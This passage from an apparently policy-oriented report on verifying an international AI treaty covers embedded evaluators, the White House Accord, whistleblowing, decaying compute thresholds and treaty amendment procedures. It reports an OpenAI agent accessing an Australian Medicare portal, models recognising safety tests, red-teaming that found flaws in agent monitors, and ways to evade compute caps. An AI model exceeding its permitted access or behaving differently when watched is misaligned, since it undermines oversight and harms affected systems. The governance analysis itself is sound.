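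Even an auditor with full access depends on the quality of the tests, and a good test may soon become too easy. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science of evaluation and the field's independence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company much as employees do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

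METR has the most extensive access so far. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

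SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in this tier investigate narrowly defined questions and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. Meanwhile, it will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

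Evaluators' right to publish was disputed from the start. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. Companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator could take secrets to a competitor. But the information a company most wants to protect may also show that its model is dangerous.

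METR's *Updates* report that two outsiders, employees of METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These findings are a good reason to have people test monitoring equipment instead of trusting its design. Evaluators are also targets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

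The biggest weakness of these arrangements is that companies can end them. METR and Redwood praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them after the Hugging Face attack and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about not being invited back.

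Governments would also have to agree on which evaluators to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with the dangers of AI. If Americans can't agree on which American evaluators are impartial, the Chinese government is unlikely to accept those evaluators' reports unless its own experts took part in the evaluations.

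### The White House Accord and national institutes

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and have an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

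This is a sensible structure for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and an easy test and still claim to comply.

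Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord's wording with that of binding agreements its author helped negotiate for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments. The accord says the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the controls, and no government lawyer would accept either word in a CFIUS agreement. The signatories use "will" when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

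Governments have few resources of their own for checking AI companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main American testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now renamed to refer to "Super Intelligence"), at only $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

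The American agency has worked with companies on a voluntary basis. In 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Lee and Hedlin question whether any US agency would have enough computing power to run its own tests under the accord.

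China has the opposite problem. Lee and Hedlin say its government has broad authority over technology companies and has already sent officials into laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But China has no specialised central AI safety body, and many of its best technical experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or records. An international inspectorate would need both authority and expertise, which no single body in either country currently combines.

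### When companies report on themselves

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and the accord sets no deadline for such reports. A case in Australia shows the delay that can result. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

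At least ten weeks passed between the agent's access and OpenAI's report to the government. For the first month or more, OpenAI didn't know about the access. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Until it did, the government couldn't use the company's information to work out what the agent had reached or to protect the portal.

A rule requiring companies to report within three days would have shortened the delay by one to five weeks. It would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed, which only better monitoring of its agents could have reduced. Under an international agreement, a similar delay could be much more serious, because ten weeks would be long enough to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 on 2,000 H100 chips.

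### Whistleblowers and interviews

Frontier models still take a lot of people to build. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (not including Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 per cent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent.

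A government that wanted to cheat would pick the 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. They would also share the same beliefs and fears, so their decisions would not be independent. As AI systems do more of the work of building AI, small teams will be able to do more. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to build and maintain the data centres, and suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could perhaps be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

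Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. An AI agreement may produce no fines to share, so its members would have to fund the rewards. They should pay only for information that proves to be correct, to avoid encouraging false reports.

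Regular private meetings between inspectors and staff may be the best protection against suppression. If only people with something to report ask for a meeting, the employer can easily guess who talked. If inspectors interview everyone, or a random sample, a whistleblower's meeting looks like any other. Interviews can also catch people who meant to keep quiet, because large groups have difficulty telling the same lie consistently. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would help but don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

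Reprisal is a concern even in countries with strong legal protections. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". The three warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

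OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. But whatever the company's motives were, employees who have to guess which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less. An agreement should therefore state in advance what staff may tell inspectors and prevent employers from punishing them for it.

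Whistleblower protections would be much harder to enforce in a country whose government was itself breaking the agreement. A whistleblower there might face prison, and a reward would be of little use unless they and their family could leave the country. Interviewing staff also carries a risk, because it gives foreign intelligence services an excellent opportunity to recruit spies. States will use their intelligence services in any case, and according to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

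### Checking a ban on research

Evidence from people matters most for enforcing a ban on certain kinds of AI research, because a small experiment may use too few chips for any meter to distinguish it from ordinary work. Inspectors could ask researchers what they are working on, review their code and compare their answers with the company's hiring and computing records. Wasil and colleagues point out that researchers could avoid these inspections by doing the work in an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. Inspectors would then have to keep track of the people who know how to do the forbidden research, including those who have left for jobs in other fields.

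This would be extremely intrusive. A researcher might have to explain a private notebook or a conversation with a friend, and an official who disliked the researcher could treat an innocent idea as a violation. A narrow definition of the forbidden work would limit such abuse, but would also make forbidden work easier to describe as something else.

Published research might provide some clues without interviews. Krawec proposes a public database of AI papers, patents, announcements and other open sources, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. He considers it highly feasible because nobody would need a government's permission to build it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that his American and British colleagues had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a secret bomb project. Under a research ban, though, honest scientists would also stop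 publishing on the forbidden topic, so a lack of papers would no longer suggest a secret project.

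## Why rules on AI go out of date

A compute limit such as 10^24 FLOP goes out of date because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, although a good part of it comes from better data. Inspectors with good devices might one day be able to show that nobody in a country had exceeded the limit, but that would not show that the limit was still the right one.

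### How long a threshold lasts

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then

compute needed after t years = initial compute / r^t.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), an ability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after.

The formula also shows how long a cap will work. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and the parties cap training at 10^24, which is 1,000 times lower. The cap will keep out the dangerous model until r^t reaches 1,000, which takes 6.3 years if r is 3 but only 3.9 years if r is 6. The figure of 10^27 is invented, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason to set the limit low. But a lower limit only delays the date when the cap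 stops working, by 2.1 years for each tenfold cut if r is 3 and by 1.3 years if r is 6.

*The Closing Window* distinguishes two problems. First, developers in monitored data centres could train dangerous models without breaking the limit, and the parties would have to vote for a lower one to prevent this. Second, other developers could train such models on clusters too small to be monitored. Lowering the limit wouldn't help inspectors find these clusters, and satellites already struggle to find sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. According to the paper, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

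The number of chips is growing too. Gan assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year. If r is 3, the world's chips could then carry out twelve times as many training runs of a given quality each year as the year before.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The estimates of r range from about 3 to about 60, partly because researchers have measured different things.

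In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They fitted a formula relating this to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the date. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, which makes r about 2.7, usually rounded to 3. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to an r between 1.8 and 6.3. The estimate is now historical, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

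Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure ability more broadly. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most benchmarks become too easy within months or years. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

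The estimate of 6 for r is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k, which depends on 12 models. Two of the three Llama families give yearly gains by factors of 4 and 5, and the third gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. If r is 1, thresholds don't go out of date at all, and if it is 50, they are nearly useless within a couple of years.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI ability falls. For each of about a dozen levels of ability, it finds the models that set a new record for low training compute and fits a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 each year, while a weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60. The paper's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to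 200.

This method is simple, but each line rests on only a few models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a twofold yearly gain at one level of ability and a 30,000-fold gain at another. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the estimate too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and newer models use more computation when they answer. But the commenter also predicted a thirteenfold gain at one level of ability over the following year, so their disagreement was smaller than it first seemed.

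Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It is an informal article by a researcher who worked on some of the earlier estimates, and it acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, especially for post-training, and the statistical methods assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is false.

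For a treaty, the right value of r depends on whether the dangerous model already exists. If it does, other developers can train on its output, hire people who worked on it, or be encouraged by knowing that it can be built, so the catch-up estimates apply. If the treaty prevents anyone from building it, developers have no such model to catch up with, and the estimate of 6, which leaves out models known to have been copied from stronger ones, is a better guide. This is a good argument for agreeing on a cap before anyone trains the model it is meant to prevent.

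### Sixteen chips, three years later

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take about five years to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and few people would wait that long. The table shows how long the same 16 chips would need three years later to train a model of the same ability. The last column shows how long a cap would last if it started out 1,000 times lower than the compute needed for a dangerous model.

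| Yearly gain (r) | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Life of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 68 days | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 8.5 days | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 11 hours | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 12 minutes | 1.7 years |

The 12-minute figure is not a reliable forecast, because the catch-up estimates come from about two years of data and a rate that high would probably not last three more years. But the first two rows are already worrying. If r is 3, the run still exceeds 10^22 FLOP and would legally need approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. If r is 6, the run wouldn't even need approval.

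Reaching the ability of a 10^24 FLOP model is not a disaster in itself, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute and anyone can download it. The example matters because the same thing would happen to any level of ability, including a dangerous one.

These figures assume that r stays constant and is the same for small and large training runs. They also assume that whoever owns the 16 chips knows the latest methods and has the data to use them.

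### Why the trend may not continue

Small developers may benefit much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding improvements from other studies.

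Much of the difference seems to come from methods that work better the more compute a developer has. The most important was the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, in nearly all current language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, compared with about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP. A compute cap alone might therefore slow algorithmic progress, and people with 16 chips might gain much less than the table suggests.

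It would be comforting to leave it there, but there are two reasons for caution.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Developers have also had little reason to make small training runs as good as possible, because the leading companies could always buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute were limited for a long time, developers might learn to make better and better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

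Progress also differs between abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether later models did better. The earlier estimates remained largely accurate on four of six benchmarks, but the best attainable score in mathematics kept rising. A compute threshold might therefore remain a decent guide to some abilities for years but become a poor guide to others.

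*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies can keep some of their methods and data secret, so smaller developers may catch up more slowly than the averages suggest. A slower catch-up helps against a hidden project with 16 chips, but not against a leading company that obeys the cap and uses its secret methods just below it.

Progress could also speed up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at r = 3. Another invention like that could make a threshold obsolete with little warning. AI systems may also take over more of the research. In Gan's model, more capable systems make research faster, so the first half of the rise in ability takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they show how a threshold could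 look safe for a year and then fail within a few months.

### What a limit on training compute misses

A developer can improve a model without a large new training run, for example by using more compute for inference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that held under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a lawful model could perform like an older one trained with 10^25. It would need more compute to run, but the cap doesn't limit that compute.

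*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rough estimate that a developer who uses 10 to 100 times more compute for training can cut the compute for each answer about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a developer short of training compute could make up for it by using ten times as much compute on every answer. That would be expensive for a service with millions of customers, but cheap for somebody who needs one good answer. The MIRI analysis mentions an experiment in which AI models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

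Developers can also get round a limit on training compute by training an existing model further. The weights already contain the result of an expensive training run, so they can add new skills with a small fraction of the original compute. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach in about six months.

A developer can also train a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with only 3 per cent of the compute. Only that 3 per cent would count towards a compute threshold, not the compute used for the original model. A rule could require developers to count the compute behind any model they distil from, but inspectors would then need to know where the training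 data came from, and text has no reliable label showing its source.

Finally, a developer can spread training over many sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes, so slow connections are enough. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each, about 1,000 chips in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, or in two months if spreading the work halved its efficiency. No site would have more chips than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. The training would still break the cap, which applies to the whole run, but inspectors would have to find out that the 63 sites were working together.

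### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Existing laws use thresholds to decide who has to do extra safety work, while the treaty proposals use them to decide what to forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the proposed thresholds from four proposals: the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and others, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

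| Law or proposal | Training compute | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes a "systemic risk"; the developer must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer had to report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
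| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 10^26 FLOP, including later training | The developer has transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval above the lower figure, ban above the higher | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |
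| Miotti and others | 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP | Licence above the lower figure, ban above the higher | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP | Licence above the lower figure, ban above the higher | Proposal |

The loosest ban has a compute threshold 1,000 times that of the strictest. If r is 3, that difference equals 6.3 years of progress. The largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the bans proposed by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid developers to repeat training runs they have already done. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow somewhat larger runs than today's.

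Miotti also limits the speed of a cluster to 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s), and Aguirre to 10^20 (about 100,000). At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at Miotti's limit would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so other states would have plenty of time to notice a violation. But if r is 3, then after three years of progress the same cluster could match that result in three and a half months, so speed limits need revision as well.

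A legal threshold can also become too strict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. If smaller developers' runs grew as fast, a developer who uses 10^24 FLOP today would pass the EU's threshold in less than a year and a half, perhaps with a model that was ordinary by then. Regulators would have to process more and more ordinary models while some dangerous ones stayed below the threshold. This would be a nuisance under a law about paperwork, but a much bigger problem under a treaty that relies on a cap to prevent catastrophe.

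### Would another kind of rule last longer?

Al Ramiah and colleagues oppose using tests of what a model can do as the trigger for a pause, because a test can only find dangers that somebody has thought of. Testing a finished model is also late, because a dangerous model would already exist and somebody could steal it.

Tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues (2025) point out that a single benchmark can miss even major differences between models. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is better. A licensing rule based on a hard test could therefore cover almost no models at first and every leading model a year or two later, when the test could no longer show which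 was the most capable.

Some models can also recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous in use. Testers can make tests more realistic, but they may have to keep doing so as models improve.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a better use for capability tests, which is to lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. The test would then measure how outdated the threshold had become, and would not have to detect every danger. Ho and colleagues' 2025 method might help. In simulated data, it could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration,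 so an alarm would justify an investigation but would be a poor reason to change a treaty automatically.

Rules based on a developer's size go out of date more slowly, because better algorithms don't move a large company below the threshold. California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This makes sense for a law on safety reports, since large companies can afford them and the most capable models have mostly come from well-funded developers. A treaty with the same threshold would leave a large gap, because it wouldn't cover a secret government laboratory or a new company funded by investors, neither of which has revenue.

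Spending limits apply to the project instead of the company, but they go out of date in much the same way as compute thresholds. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation costs about $140 million. If r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, is 3, training a model with the same ability would cost about $5 million three years later, and less if chips had become cheaper.

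A list of banned activities, such as letting an AI system design its successor, goes out of date when somebody invents a method that isn't on it. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues suggest letting developers use only approved methods. A new method would then be illegal until somebody approved it, so an out-of-date list would block harmless work instead of allowing dangerous work. This is safer, but researchers and companies would have good reason to object to it.

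### Restricting research to slow the decay

Scher and colleagues also propose restricting the research that makes r so high. They describe such restrictions as controversial and normally a bad idea. But they argue that if algorithms kept improving for long enough, states would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues would consider this morally undesirable even if it were possible.

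Developers could keep working on specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but not on more capable general models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

If the restrictions cut r from 3 to 1.5, a cap with a 1,000-fold margin would last 17 years instead of 6.3. Nobody knows whether restrictions could cut r that much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research.

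One objection is that a compute cap may already prevent much of the algorithmic progress that a research ban is meant to stop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by a member of a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that still holds, researchers who can't run large experiments will make fewer big discoveries, and states could avoid most of the intrusion that a research ban requires. But the cap in the draft still permits experiments of up to 10^24 FLOP, far more than Gundlach and colleagues used, and one important exception to the past pattern would be enough to cause trouble.

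The restrictions might also cover the wrong work. Epoch AI's article on the drivers of progress suggests that most of the gains may come from better data. A ban on new algorithms would miss those gains, while a ban that covered data would apply to companies that write practice problems or clean up text, a much larger and less clearly defined group than a few thousand specialists.

A government could also abuse its powers over researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a far greater threat to freedom. This reply will convince only people who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. People who doubt that would be giving up freedom, along with AI that is cheaper and uses less energy, to prevent something that may not happen.

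The best argument for restricting research is that one discovery could make the cap obsolete overnight. If r stayed at 3 every year, the parties would see the problem coming and could lower the cap in time. They could not do that with a sudden leap, and it is hard to see what else besides the restrictions would protect them. But enforcing the restrictions would mean checking what researchers were doing, which is among the hardest jobs for inspectors, and secret research might produce the same discovery anyway. Without the restrictions, and with r at 3, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep it as strict as it was when they signed.

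## How an international agreement can revise its rules

If the parties to an AI agreement have to cut their compute cap by two-thirds every year, they need a way to change it within months. Ordinary treaty amendment usually takes years because member governments have to consent again, which for many requires another vote in parliament.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had trouble amending its first conventions. Amendments took effect only after a share of the member governments, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted them. IMO's *Conventions* notes that this normally took more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to take effect. Suppose a convention takes effect once 25 states ratify it, and 120 eventually join. An amendment then needs 80 acceptances, and a government that never submits its acceptance has the same effect as one that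 refuses. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). None received enough acceptances to take effect, so in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included them all.

Even a successful amendment can take years to take effect. Governments adopted an amendment to the IMO's founding treaty in November 1993, and it took effect in November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. If efficiency triples each year (r = 3), the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 20,000-fold in nine years.

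Many treaties therefore put their technical details in annexes and allow simplified amendment, which changes those details without fresh ratification by every party.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can speed up a phase-out through an "adjustment". Expert panels first assess the science and the available substitutes. A party then proposes a change, and the secretariat must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough.

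A decision to adjust the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that can't accept the decision has to leave the protocol.

At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by the UN Environment Programme replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. An AI agreement could similarly require a majority of the states with large computing resources and a majority of those without.

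The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted one set of adjustments on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted a later set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Each set took about eight months to take effect, or at least 14 if the six months' notice before the meeting is included.

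The parties can also adjust each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a given amount does to the ozone layer. An AI agreement could similarly keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP but count each FLOP double if a developer used a method that halved the compute needed. Inspectors would then have to know which methods a developer had used, as well as how much compute.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol only apply to chemicals that it already controls. To add a new family of chemicals, the parties need an amendment, which each state has to ratify. An AI agreement with the same two procedures could lower its training cap quickly but would need years to start limiting inference.

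### Tacit acceptance in shipping

After its experience with the 1960 convention, the IMO adopted a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which a government's silence counts as acceptance. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first.

Under the 1974 version of SOLAS, any member government can propose a change to the technical annexes, and two-thirds of the governments voting in the Maritime Safety Committee can adopt it. The change counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses. It fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If too few object to block the change, those that objected still don't have to apply it to their own ships. According to the IMO, amendments now generally take effect within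 18 to 24 months.

The tonnage rule protects the states with the most at stake. A similar rule for AI chips would probably give the United States a veto.

The opt-out is a more serious problem for AI than for shipping, because if one country keeps training ever more capable models, the others may abandon the limit altogether. In shipping, the air is still cleaner than before even when one country's ships keep burning dirty fuel.

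A recent example is the new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic. Governments adopted it at a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026, 28 months before ships have to meet its limits. The rule takes effect on 1 September 2027 and the limits apply a year later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

Tacit acceptance does not help governments adopt a change in the first place, and no amendment procedure can do much about a powerful government that opposes the change and is willing to punish its supporters. In April 2025, governments approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, a set of rules to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. They planned to adopt it that October, but that meeting ended without a decision. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate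 against countries that supported the framework. In December 2026, governments again failed to adopt it and postponed the talks to 2027, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) notes that the rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so even if governments adopted them in January 2027, they would not take effect until May 2028.

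### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow and a fast procedure for changing its rules, and *Article XV* gives the deadlines for each. The slow procedure, which amends the convention itself, requires a third of the parties to ask for a special conference. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

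Any party can propose a change to a technical annex by sending it to the OPCW's director-general. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the director-general evaluates it, and within 90 days of that receipt, the executive council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the official notice of approval. Without objections, the process takes about a year.

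A single objection sends the proposal to the next annual conference. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type missing from the convention's lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents on 16 October 2018. The council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, but one state objected, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The proposal therefore went to the conference, which approved it on 27 November 2019. With the 180-day wait, the change could not take effect before late May 2020, more than 19 months after the proposal and over two years after the attack.

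Russia's own proposal, made in November 2018, had also met an objection. After talks with the three other governments, Russia submitted a modified version in September 2019, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes "months of wrangling" beforehand. The delay was annoying, but it gave hostile governments time to agree on the lists.

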